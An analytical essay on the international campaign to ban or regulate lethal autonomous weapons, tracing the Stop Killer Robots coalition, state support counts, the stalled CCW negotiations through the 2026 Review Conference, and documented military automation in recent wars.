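The public launch followed in London on 23 April 2013, when a friendly-looking robot crossed Parliament Square handing out bumper stickers. A month later Alston's successor, Christof Heyns, presented a report to the UN Human Rights Council that called for a global moratorium rather than a permanent ban. Heyns doubted that machines could tell civilians from combatants, or weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. He also argued that letting even a perfectly accurate machine decide to kill violates the victim's dignity. Twenty states spoke on the subject for the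 first time, beginning with Pakistan, which wanted a ban. In November the parties to the CCW agreed to start work on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" in 2014.

*How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) reports that almost all governments credit civil society with putting autonomous weapons on the UN's arms control agenda. Alston had raised the issue two years before the coalition existed, so a UN expert might have brought it to the Human Rights Council without the campaign. But no debate among governments followed his report. When Heyns presented his own report, campaigners were there to brief diplomats, and more than twenty countries sent representatives to their first side event.

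The CCW's decision was still modest. A government gives up very little by agreeing to talk, and because of the consensus rule, states that opposed any treaty had also agreed to the decision.

### Why nobody campaigned sooner

The political scientist Charli Carpenter had followed autonomous weapons since 2007 as an example of a cause campaigners neglected. As late as 2009, she found that disarmament organisations were paying the issue no attention. She attributes this to a few large organisations that act as gatekeepers. In disarmament these are Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Other groups join a cause once they adopt it, but without their support it stays marginal, however serious it is. Both gatekeepers at first dismissed autonomous weapons as too much like science fiction.

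On the day *Losing Humanity* came out, Carpenter wrote at Duck of Minerva that the involvement of these two organisations was "the single most important variable" in whether a weapons campaign became prominent. She predicted that the issue would move to the centre of the disarmament agenda, and within a year it had. Her prediction is stronger evidence than an explanation made with hindsight, although the coalition had already formed and specialists could have known its plans.

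Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen think the gatekeepers have less power than this. In their view, a small circle of professional campaigners, who know one another from earlier campaigns and often change employers, largely decides what to work on next. In 2008, for example, Richard Moyes of Landmine Action expressed interest in a campaign on autonomous weapons but found little support among his colleagues. Three years later he co-founded Article 36 with Thomas Nash, who had coordinated the campaign against cluster munitions, and the new group called for a ban the following spring. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen argue that Human Rights Watch then hurried to join because whoever starts a campaign controls how it presents the issue.

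The dates offer some support for both accounts. Carpenter treats a speech in September 2011 by the ICRC's president, Jakob Kellenberger, as the moment when the issue became respectable. Kellenberger also discussed cyberwarfare and drones, and he asked his audience to consider whether autonomous weapons might spare civilians, so the speech was hardly a call for action against them. A month later the subject appeared in an internal planning memo at Human Rights Watch, which fits Carpenter's account. But Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch recalled that the memo then circulated for about a year "with no particular urgency", and Article 36 made its call during that year. The sequence suggests that Article 36, the smaller group, prompted Human Rights Watch to act, but it doesn't prove it, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen quote nobody at Human Rights Watch who gives this as the reason.

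Two of their other claims are weaker. They expect new campaigns to start when an old one ends and frees its staff, yet in 2012 many of the same people were already running campaigns against nuclear weapons and explosive weapons in towns. They also say that Human Rights Watch replaced ICRAC's preference for regulation with a ban that suited its own skills, but ICRAC had called for a prohibition three years before it had any such partner.

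The ICRC's record fits Carpenter's account poorly. It held expert meetings but did not call for new binding rules until 2021, eight years after the London launch, and the subject had been on the CCW's agenda for most of that time. The support of one gatekeeper was evidently enough. Five years of warnings from academics had achieved little, so Carpenter seems to be right that a large organisation had to adopt the cause before governments would take notice, but her critics better explain where the idea of a campaign came from.

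### Members, money and methods

The coalition had 160 member organisations in 66 countries by May 2020, more than 250 in over 70 countries by 2024, and over 300 by the time of its *Annual Report 2025*. The landmine campaign, its model, had more than a thousand.

These totals overstate how much work the members do. In 2017 Wareham, then the coordinator, told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that funding was "dropping off" and that she was struggling to keep the necessary people in place. Article 36 was prioritizing explosive weapons and a nuclear ban. On the website of another founding member of the steering committee, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, the phrase "nuclear ban negotiations" appeared 228 times and "killer robots" 28 times.

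Human Rights Watch coordinated the coalition until 2021, and a steering committee of member organisations takes the main decisions. Mines Action Canada managed its money and staff until 2025, when the coalition became an independent association with a secretariat in Geneva. Stop Killer Robots notes that its executive director came from the ICRC, so staff are still moving between these organisations. In 2025 the coalition widened its remit to include software that helps soldiers choose targets, though a treaty on autonomous weapons remains its main aim.

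The campaign directs much of its effort at diplomats. It publishes legal and technical reports, holds briefings alongside UN meetings and pays for campaigners from many countries to attend. National members lobby ministries at home, and in 2025 they persuaded 41 parliamentarians in eight countries to sign a pledge. The campaign has also encouraged scientists to write open letters and, more recently, asked investors to support a treaty.

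The campaign has had less success in building a mass movement. In a 2018 survey of 26 countries, more than 60 per cent of respondents opposed autonomous weapons, but people can hold that opinion without acting on it. The coalition's documentary *Immoral Code* has had over 150,000 views on YouTube and screenings in more than twenty countries, according to dig.watch's *Stop Killer Robots*. The film is useful to local organisers, but its audience is small for a global campaign.

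### A weapon without victims

Laura Boillot, who had helped run the campaign against cluster munitions, said in 2017 that, unlike with landmines, campaigners could not present victims of killer robots because no army had used the weapons.

Autonomous weapons also cause no characteristic injury. They may fire ordinary bullets or missiles, and the wound is the same whether a person or a computer chose the target. Campaigners against blinding lasers had no victims to point to either, but people could imagine going blind.

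Autonomous weapons are hard even to identify. Rosert and Sauer point out that autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon and that may operate for only part of a mission. A drone that picks its own targets can look exactly like one that a pilot controls. This makes autonomous weapons difficult to stigmatise, since stigma depends on a clear line between what is acceptable and what is not.

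Campaigners eventually adopted the definition in the Pentagon's 2012 directive, which is based on what a weapon does without human intervention rather than how it is built. By this definition, some autonomous weapons already existed, including the Israeli Harpy, a munition that circles over an area until it finds something to strike. That was a good answer to anyone who called the subject science fiction. But it also meant that a "pre-emptive" ban might cover weapons armies had already bought, which made it harder to present the ban as a precaution that required little sacrifice.

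Wareham credits Jody Williams, the Nobel laureate from the landmine campaign, with coining the name "killer robots", although Sparrow had used it as the title of an article in 2007. The name was short and alarming, and journalists liked it, but they tended to illustrate their stories with a picture of the robot from the Terminator films. This let opponents of a treaty say that diplomats were wasting time on speculation. Rosert and Sauer regard the name as a mixed blessing, which seems fair. Far fewer people would have heard of the issue without it, but campaigners had to spend years explaining that they did not mean humanoid machines.

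### From a ban to human control

Article 36 proposed meaningful human control as a way around the problem of definition, and set out the idea's main elements in a 2016 paper. A treaty would require people to keep real control over the selection and attack of targets, rather than list forbidden machines. This rule would apply to any weapon and would remain useful longer than a list as technology changed.

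The coalition adopted the idea gradually. In 2019 it published a proposal for a treaty that included a duty to maintain human control. But in its *Campaigner's Kit*, updated in 2020, Wareham wrote that the goal was still a pre-emptive ban and called human control the "positive way of framing this goal". By 2025, in a statement to UN delegates titled *80th session of the United Nations General Assembly, First Committee*, the coalition was asking for a treaty "to prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons.

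The coalition concedes that some autonomous weapons will remain legal. It wants to prohibit those that target people and those that people cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate the others. A system that shoots down incoming missiles, for example, could be lawful under the right conditions.

The phrase has spread well beyond the coalition. Two UN experts used it in 2016 when they recommended prohibiting weapons without such control, and ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a November statement, urges states to act now to preserve that control. The phrase's vagueness is part of its appeal. Rosert and Sauer call the concept "fuzzy" and write that most governments merely pay lip service to it. A government can support human control and still disagree with others about whether an officer who switches on a weapon and walks away is exercising it.

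The change also makes support harder to measure. Thirty states wanted a ban in 2020. The coalition now counts 130 in favour of a binding treaty (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*), but this larger group has agreed to something less demanding than a ban.

### Rosert and Sauer's advice

Rosert and Sauer want autonomous weapons regulated and think the coalition has lobbied, educated diplomats and built alliances well. But they object that it copied its argument, the type of rule it seeks and its choice of forum from campaigns against very different weapons, and they propose changing all three.

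Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, would put human dignity ahead of danger to civilians in the case for a ban. ICRAC, Human Rights Watch and Heyns had all stressed that machines could not distinguish civilians from soldiers, an argument that had worked against landmines and cluster munitions. But engineers may one day build machines that distinguish them as well as people do, and the argument would then favour the weapons. Rosert and Sauer also object on moral grounds that if the only problem is that civilians might die, it would be acceptable to let machines kill soldiers. A reader replying to Carpenter's 2012 post similarly warned that a debate about the limits of AI was a weak foundation for a ban. Carpenter answered that campaigners choose the argument most likely to persuade their audience, and that Human Rights Watch's mandate tied it to humanitarian law.

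One objection to the dignity argument is that a soldier is equally dead whether a person or a machine chose the target. Rosert and Sauer reply that the difference matters to the victim, whom the machine treats as a data point, and even more to the society doing the killing, which no longer has to bear the moral burden. The second point is more persuasive, since bombs and shells already kill people whom nobody has considered as individuals. Another objection is that dignity is too vague for law. Rosert and Sauer answer, reasonably, that the laws of war already rely on vague ideas such as proportionality and unnecessary suffering.

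The coalition has partly followed this advice. Its new mission statement refers to threats to "humanity and human dignity", and its campaign against "digital dehumanisation" is based on the same idea. But it still makes the older argument. In its 2025 report, it blames weak regulation for harm to civilians in current wars, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warns that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

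Events have not clearly favoured either the argument from dignity or the argument from danger to civilians. The dignity argument has made little headway in the CCW, which deals with the law of war. In March 2025 the coalition complained that the draft under discussion there reflected neither the ethical concerns nor a ban on weapons that target people. The danger to civilians is easier to argue now than in 2020, because there are reports of autonomous weapons in real wars. Campaigners would probably be unwise to give up either argument.

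Rosert and Sauer advised the coalition to demand a duty of human control instead of a ban on a category of weapons. The coalition has moved further on this than on their other recommendations, though it kept some prohibitions. The shift began before they published, as they acknowledge, so their article cannot have caused it. Their reasoning has held up well, since states that never agreed on a list of banned weapons have made some progress on a text about human control.

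Rosert and Sauer suggested that the coalition campaign for majority votes in the CCW, where consensus is a custom that the convention does not strictly require. They thought it too early to negotiate elsewhere, because only thirty states wanted a ban and no influential government was leading the effort the way Canada had led the one on landmines. The coalition instead turned to the UN General Assembly, where no single state can block a resolution, while continuing to press for negotiations in the CCW.

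Rosert and Sauer were right that consensus would be the main obstacle. The CCW's review conference ended on 20 November 2026 without agreement to start negotiating binding rules. The parties extended the drafting work to 2028 and left open whether the result will be binding, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* had listed 98 states in favor of binding rules. The CCW has 128 parties, so a majority vote would very probably have approved negotiations.

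It is less clear that majority voting was ever achievable. Governments that rely on the consensus rule would resist losing it, and some that want a treaty may want to keep the rule for other subjects. Even after a successful vote, a CCW protocol would bind only the states that accepted it, so the result might look much like a treaty negotiated outside the CCW. By Rosert and Sauer's own criteria, the case for negotiating elsewhere is also stronger than when they advised against it, because far more states now support binding rules and Austria has taken on much of the leading role that they found missing in 2020.

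## How many states came to support a treaty, and why none was negotiated

In September 2026 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 130 governments in favour of a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, more than the 122 that signed the landmine treaty in 1997. Yet fourteen years after the campaign was founded, governments have not agreed to start negotiating a treaty, whereas the landmine campaign got one in five years. One reason is that the talks take place in a forum where any one state can stop them. Another is that many of the 130 have committed themselves to rather little.

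### From five states to 130

Until 2020 the campaign published lists of governments that had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The campaign's *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2017) lists Pakistan as the first, on 30 May 2013, followed a year later by Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Cuba. The next three figures in the table come from the editions of April 2018, November 2018 and October 2019. The March 2020 edition still listed thirty states, and Human Rights Watch (2020) named the same thirty that August. The April 2025 figure comes from *The Political Landscape* (2025), a guide for general readers, which got it from Automated Decision Research, the campaign's own monitoring team. The latest figure comes from that team's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An interested party therefore did all the counting.

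| Date | States | What they supported | New states per year since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | 1 | A ban | – |
| May 2014 | 5 | A ban | 4 |
| May 2017 | 19 | A ban | 5 |
| April 2018 | 26 | A ban | 8 |
| November 2018 | 28 | A ban | 3 |
| October 2019 | 30 | A ban | 2 |
| August 2020 | 30 | A ban | 0 |
| April 2025 | 129 | Any legally binding instrument | Not comparable |
| September 2026 | 130 | Any legally binding instrument | Less than 1 |

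The rise from 30 to 129 is partly due to a change of definition. The early lists left out governments that wanted binding regulation but no ban, while the later ones include them. Sri Lanka, for example, was not among the 30, but in the 2020 talks it dismissed the CCW's voluntary Guiding Principles as insufficient for the regulation it wanted. Human Rights Watch (2021) found "widespread support for a legal instrument" in those talks. More than 30 states therefore already supported a binding instrument in 2020, though nobody seems to have published a figure.

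### Whether support sped up

Finnemore and Sikkink thought a norm needed the support of one-third of states to tip, which is 65 of the UN's 193 members. Thirty states called for a ban, but two of them, the Holy See and the State of Palestine, are not UN members, which leaves 28, or about 15 per cent. The list was also growing more slowly, from eight new states a year in 2017–18 to none in 2020. If the norm in question is a ban, it stalled at less than half the tipping threshold.

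Support for a binding instrument passed 65 states at some point between August 2020 and April 2025. Even if it did so in August 2020, another 64 states joined in under five years, or about fourteen a year, and a later date would mean a faster pace. The ban list had grown by about four a year. The two lists measure different things, so this comparison exaggerates the acceleration, but some acceleration probably did happen. An undated advocacy page, *Solutions*, describes a surge in 2024 but gives no figures.

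Growth then nearly stopped, with the count rising by only one in the sixteen months after April 2025. *Twelve Countries Say No to Banning Autonomous Weapons* (Fleck, 2026) gives a lower figure of 127 for January 2026, but its categories add up to 192 states instead of 195, so the drop may be an error or a reclassification. A plateau need not mean that a norm has failed, since signatures of the landmine treaty also levelled off. But more than fifty governments still have no declared position on autonomous weapons. If states were bandwagoning, a two-thirds majority should be influencing these governments, yet their positions have hardly changed.

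A third of the CCW's 128 parties is 43. The campaign has not published a breakdown of the 130 by CCW membership and date, but its monitors also count the states willing to negotiate on the basis of the CCW's draft text. In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement to that effect for 42 countries. The total reached 46 by the end of the year, 72 after a session in March 2026 and 76 that September, including 70 CCW parties. On this measure, support passed a third of the parties between September 2025 and March 2026, and it accelerated at about the point the theory predicts. But only four more states joined in the next six months, and much of the increase of 26 in March probably came from a single statement by the African Group, in which one delegation speaks for many states.

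### Regional declarations

Latin American governments supported a ban early. They made up twelve of the nineteen states on the 2017 list and half of the thirty in 2020. Eight of the thirty were African. Austria was the only European Union member among them, and Cuba was the only Caribbean island state.

The regional declarations came later. Latin American and Caribbean governments jointly called for a treaty at a conference in Costa Rica in February 2023, the Caribbean Community issued its own declaration that September, and West African governments did the same in Sierra Leone in April 2024. Most Latin American governments had already called for a treaty individually, so the Costa Rican declaration cannot have persuaded them. The Caribbean and West Africa are better tests of peer influence, because apart from Cuba and Ghana, none of their governments had been on the list in 2020. Within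 four years they were endorsing a treaty as blocs. They seem to have followed the few neighbours that had already committed themselves, as there is no sign of strong pressure from their own voters.

Convenience may also explain some of the support. Small foreign ministries cannot follow every negotiation in Geneva and often leave disarmament to a regional group. A government that does not object to the group's text is then counted as a supporter. Shared interests would produce the same pattern, since few of these countries make advanced weapons and many would be targets of such weapons. Nobody has separated these explanations statistically.

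Timing alone is also poor evidence of influence. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) reported that Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti all backed a ban at a single CCW meeting in April 2018. Governments so far apart are unlikely to have been copying one another. Their announcements more likely coincided because diplomats announce new positions at meetings.

### What the supporters have agreed to

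By late 2026 there were four different totals in circulation, and campaigners and journalists did not always say which one they meant.

| Measure | States | What a state had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Vote in a General Assembly committee, October 2026 | 163 | Vote for a call on the CCW to begin negotiating "an instrument" |
| General support for a binding instrument | 130 | Say so at some point since monitoring began |
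| Support recorded halfway through the Review Conference | 98 | Support, or be open to, negotiating a binding instrument |
| Support for negotiating on the existing text | 76 | Accept a particular draft as the starting point |

The vote on 29 October was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). At least 33 of the governments voting in favour are not among the 130. They could comfortably vote yes because the resolution left open whether the "instrument" would be binding. Of the twelve states that Fleck lists as opponents of a treaty, only Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the resolution. The other seven, including Britain, India and Japan, did not think it worth opposing.

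In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution to set up a UN meeting on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. Almost as many states, 163, supported the more demanding resolution of 2026, which is a mild sign of strength. But two more states, the United States and Israel, voted no, and they matter more to the treaty's purpose than most of the states that voted yes.

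The campaign's headline counts 98 states as supporting a binding instrument, but Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to negotiating" one. The figure is therefore a less certain count of supporters than the headline suggests, because a government that is open to negotiating may still reject the resulting treaty.

The 76 have agreed to something more definite, because it is based on a draft text. Automated Decision Research notes, though, that some of them have never explicitly supported a legal instrument, so they may be willing to negotiate on the draft in the hope that it ends up voluntary. The 76 are therefore not simply the most committed part of the 130. They also endorsed earlier versions of the draft, before the expert group weakened it in September 2026.

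Few of the states that support a treaty speak often in the talks. Automated Decision Research found that 26 countries spoke five times or more at the March 2026 session. Thirteen of these supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had no declared position. By the last morning of the final session in September, only Russia, the United States and South Korea had spoken ten times or more, and all three oppose a treaty. A state can support a treaty without speaking often, but delegations that take part throughout a negotiation over wording have more effect on the text than those that sign a statement and leave.

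### Twelve years of talks

The CCW's parties held three annual meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016 and then created a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). The group could make recommendations, but only the parties could decide to start treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch blames India, Israel, Russia and the United States for repeatedly using the consensus rule to block such a decision.

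The states that oppose a treaty mainly argue that no new law is needed. All states accept that the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, so an attack that fails to distinguish soldiers from civilians is already illegal, whatever carried it out. The Irish Times (2026) reports this as the position of Russia and the United States. The American preference for voluntary rules does not depend on who is president. Under Joe Biden, the State Department official Josh Dorosin told a Geneva meeting that the United States wanted "a non-binding code of conduct", according to Truthout. Supporters of a treaty answer that existing law assumes a person makes the judgement and can be held accountable for it, and that states disagree about what the law demands when a machine selects the target. Human Rights Watch (2021) argued that this disagreement was a reason for new rules. That seems right,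 though clearer rules could in principle be voluntary.

In 2023 the parties agreed, as a compromise, that the group would formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). This allowed opponents to take part without conceding that a treaty would follow, and supporters to work on something that resembled one. The Dutch chair produced a "rolling text", which he revised after each session.

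The draft differed from the campaign's demands in two ways. Campaigners ask for meaningful human control, but the draft, in the version ThePrint quotes, proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control", which leaves governments more room to decide what the context permits. It also did not ban weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) still urged states to negotiate from the text and add the ban once talks had begun. This was a reasonable risk, since 70 CCW parties were willing to start from the draft and far fewer had ever backed a ban. But it meant that the campaign's best recent count measured support for a weaker standard than its own.

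Pressure for a decision grew during 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year, but in March the chair of the expert group said that this deadline would realistically be missed. In a joint appeal in August, Guterres and the Red Cross called the November Review Conference "the clearest path available" to negotiations, according to the ICRC. Review conferences are held only every five years. The chair later told a United Nations committee that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the report was significantly watered down before it was adopted.

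### The Review Conference

On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, circulated a draft mandate. It gave negotiators fifteen days in 2027 and fifteen in 2028 to produce a protocol, a binding treaty attached to the CCW. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed a faster timetable, with twenty-five days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. Stop Killer Robots also wanted a one-year limit, and dismissed in advance any mandate for less than a protocol as "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject".

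Russia first held up the conference over a different matter, the speaking rights of observers. The European Union attends the CCW as an observer and had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. In the week before the conference, Russia refused to approve the agendas of two routine CCW meetings unless observers spoke only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". It also wanted the whole observer segment to stop if any party complained of a breach. Both meetings ended without an agenda (Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). Ireland said the conditions amounted to a veto over what observers could say, and the United States and Britain also objected.

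When the Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November, Russia blocked its agenda as well, as reported in Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The dispute was unrelated to autonomous weapons, but it used up part of the five-day meeting.

Delegates did discuss the mandate that week, partly behind closed doors. The most detailed account is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. The article relies in places on unnamed delegates, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports the same outcome.

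A clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed. One alternative replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and another changed "protocol" to "instrument or instruments". A further sentence suggested that the result would mainly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary", which came close to writing the Russian and American argument into the mandate.

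On Friday afternoon a proposal for a "framework protocol" appeared, although nobody seemed to know what that was. During the night the supporters of a treaty gave up the term, and then the commitment to a protocol. They tried an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and a presumption that it would be a protocol, then dropped the presumption. At about two in the morning the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three on Saturday 21 November, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

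Delegates repeated a story that Moscow had not authorized the Russian team to accept negotiations of any kind. If so, the long night of concessions could never have produced a mandate to negotiate. It is also strange for a party to the CCW to object to the deleted phrase, because the convention's full name refers to "prohibitions or restrictions" on the use of certain weapons.

Under the final mandate, the expert group is to develop an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. The group will then recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, and the parties will decide, also by consensus. Any party can therefore block a treaty in 2028, as Russia did in 2026.

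The majority accepted this partly because the expert group's mandate expired at the end of the year, and the talks could not continue without agreement on a new one. Russia could accept that outcome, while states that had spent twelve years on the talks wanted to keep them going. When decisions require consensus, the side more willing to let talks fail has the advantage, even if it is heavily outnumbered.

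### Whether it was a step forward

The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026). Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended it by saying that the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate unattainable. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could be seen as half empty. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down, and the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate decision to negotiate.

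Switzerland ran the conference and had reason to present it as a success, but its claim has some substance. Under the 2023 mandate the group could draft only elements of an instrument, and it may now draft the instrument itself. But the parties still have not decided what kind of document they are writing, although they explicitly had the chance to. By the standard Stop Killer Robots set in October, states should have rejected the mandate. The new mandate seems to be a very small step that took three years.

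The United States and Russia both opposed a treaty, but for different reasons. The United States preferred voluntary norms, which implies that some shared standard would be useful. Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons and that any discussion must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The American position leaves more room for a deal, though probably only on a voluntary code. Such a code would be a rival to the norm a treaty would set, and governments could adopt it without giving anything up.

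### Ways around the consensus rule

Consensus was meant to keep the main military powers inside the CCW. The reasoning was that rules on weapons do little good if the states with the weapons reject them. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus has turned from an aspiration into "a requirement without which action is impossible". The CCW's last new protocol, on unexploded munitions left behind by wars, dates from 2003.

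Rosert and Sauer suggested majority voting inside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots has pointed to another route, Article 8 of the convention, which lets any party send the UN secretary-general a proposal for a new protocol. He must then consult all the parties, and if a majority (at least 65) agree, he convenes a negotiating conference open to every state. Russia could not veto that decision. In September, 70 parties were on record as ready to negotiate, so supporters appear to have had the majority they needed.

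There are two difficulties. The first is that Article 8 also provides that such a conference adopts protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Objectors who attended could try to reclaim their veto when a protocol came up for adoption. The second difficulty is political. Brazil, speaking for 47 countries in September, referred to negotiations "within the CCW" and promised to work with all delegations "towards a consensus outcome". Signing that statement did not commit governments to bypassing Russia and the United States, and some presumably signed for that reason.

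The General Assembly decides by majority vote, and 163 votes would be more than enough to open negotiations there. Human Rights Watch favours the Assembly because every UN member takes part, while dozens of states do not belong to the CCW. But it is easier for governments to urge the CCW to negotiate than to replace it, so a vote on replacing it would draw a smaller majority. The remaining option is a separate process among willing governments, like those that produced the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. In the days before the Review Conference, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare one, and said she would be "very surprised" if Russia and the United States accepted legal limits in the CCW. The campaign does not insist on any venue, and in its August paper it treats the choice of forum as less important than starting.

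### A treaty without the main military powers

The case for negotiating a treaty without Russia and the United States begins with the record of talks that include them, which have produced no binding text on autonomous weapons in twelve years. Without them, other governments could agree to ban weapons that target people, a ban the CCW draft leaves out. The treaty might still influence countries that don't join, as the landmine treaty influenced the United States, and according to Petrova, great-power opposition can even help. Waiting would also make the weapons harder to give up.

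The case against a treaty is that major military powers would stay out. The twelve declared opponents include the United States, Russia, Israel, India, South Korea and Britain. In 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing or making them. A treaty among the rest would mostly bind states that have few such weapons to give up. Some members might also leave. Estonia and Poland oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons and have just left the landmine treaty, both out of fear of Russia. Other governments would be tempted to leave if a neighbour's army came to rely on weapons that they had renounced. Landmines were an old weapon of disputed value when states banned them, whereas many governments expect autonomy to become more useful every year.

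Defenders of the CCW can also cite the blinding laser protocol, but that success depended on the United States giving up the weapon first, and there is no sign of a similar move on autonomous weapons. A weak rule that binds the main producers would be worth more than a strict one that does not, but the CCW currently offers no rule of either kind.

On balance, the case for a separate process is stronger, provided its supporters expect it to work slowly, through stigma, and do not present it as a way to disarm the great powers. No state would have to leave the CCW. A credible rival negotiation might even make the CCW talks more productive, because opponents would have to weigh a text they can influence against one written without them. The obvious leaders are the seven governments that proposed the faster timetable. They would need to invite other states to sign a treaty by a fixed date, as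 Canada did in 1996, and they would find out fairly quickly how many of the 130 supporting states were serious about a treaty.

### Declared support and the tests

Declared support for a ban never passed any of the tests. It peaked at thirty states, and its growth was slowing by then.

Two-thirds of states have declared support for a binding instrument, about double the working figure for critical mass. They probably joined faster after 2020 than before, and in the Caribbean and West Africa at least, some seem to have joined because their neighbours did. This resembles a partial cascade. Support spread mainly among states with little to give up and levelled off in 2025 with more than fifty governments undecided, and almost none of the critical adopters joined. The United States did not oppose the General Assembly's resolution in 2024 but voted against its successor in 2026.

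## What armed forces did while the talks went on

The last of the four tests for a cascade is whether it changes what its adopters do. Between the first talks in 2014 and late 2026, armed forces used a lot of automation in Ukraine, Gaza, Sudan and Iran. Most of it was not autonomous weaponry, although campaigners and journalists often call all of it that. The difference matters for judging whether anyone has followed or broken the norm.

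Some drones steer themselves to a target a person has picked. Some software proposes targets, and a person decides whether to attack them. An autonomous weapons system selects and attacks a target without anyone approving that particular target.

### What is documented in current wars

Self-steering drones are now common in Ukraine. Both armies jam radio signals, so a pilot often loses contact with a small attack drone just before it hits. With newer models, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software tracks its image and flies the drone the rest of the way. A person still chooses the target, but with different software the same drone could search for anything that looks like a tank.

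The best-known software for proposing targets is Lavender, which the Israeli army used in Gaza to list up to 37,000 suspected militants, according to 2024 reports by +972 and Local Call. Officers told the reporters that they sometimes spent about twenty seconds on a name before approving an attack. The army denied that a machine identified militants and said that analysts checked every target. CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots*, a campaigning article, wrongly presents these lists as the work of autonomous weapons. People approved the targets, and aircrews dropped the bombs. The mistake is understandable because, if the officers' account is right, people sometimes hardly considered the attacks they approved, and a rule that merely requires human approval would have permitted that. The United States tried out its own targeting software, Project Maven, during the war in Ukraine and then used it on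 a large scale against Iran in 2026, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*.

Reports from Sudan are harder to assess. ACCORD, an African conflict-resolution institute, cites a count of 1,003 drone strikes between April 2023 and January 2026, and writes that AI-guided swarms have carried out coordinated strikes "with minimal human oversight". That would be a major development, but more detailed reporting suggests more human control. A researcher quoted in Arab News' *How foreign-backed drones are fueling atrocities in Sudan and prolonging conflict* describes the long-range attack drones of the Rapid Support Forces, one side in the war, as dependent on a ground-control station and a satellite link, which means they have human operators.

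GIGA (2026), a policy paper from a German research institute, also reports heavy use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan. But its list of examples classes the two drones it places in Ukraine, the Iranian Shahed-136 and the American Switchblade, as having a "human in the loop". The only listed weapons it classes as operating without one are the Israeli Harpy, which searches for radars, and the American Sensor-Fuzed Weapon, a bomb that scatters submunitions that detect the heat of vehicles. Both were designed in the twentieth century for use against equipment rather than people.

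There are prominent claims that newer weapons have selected and attacked targets alone. In 2021 a UN panel on Libya wrote that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had pursued retreating fighters in 2020, and that their programming let them attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not show that the drones had worked that way or killed anyone, and the manufacturer said that an operator had to choose the target. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discusses the V2U, a Russian drone that reportedly finds and attacks targets by itself. Much of the public information about it comes from Ukrainian military intelligence, which has examined recovered drones but is not neutral.

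The most specific claim concerns Ukraine's own drones. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, said ten drones had killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. Once switched to a "Terminator mode", they supposedly cut their radio links, searched for targets and struck without any human decision. Kyiv has not confirmed this, and a developer has commercial reasons to advertise what his drones can do. Officially, Ukraine fields no weapon that selects and attacks targets without human involvement. It also reportedly prohibits the use of AI in the last stage of an interception, which is hard to reconcile with all the drones that use software for that stage.

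By late 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that one of these newer weapons had chosen and killed a person by itself. This lack of confirmation is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a drone with no data link may leave no operator's log or video, as Small Wars Journal points out.

### How use can settle what is acceptable

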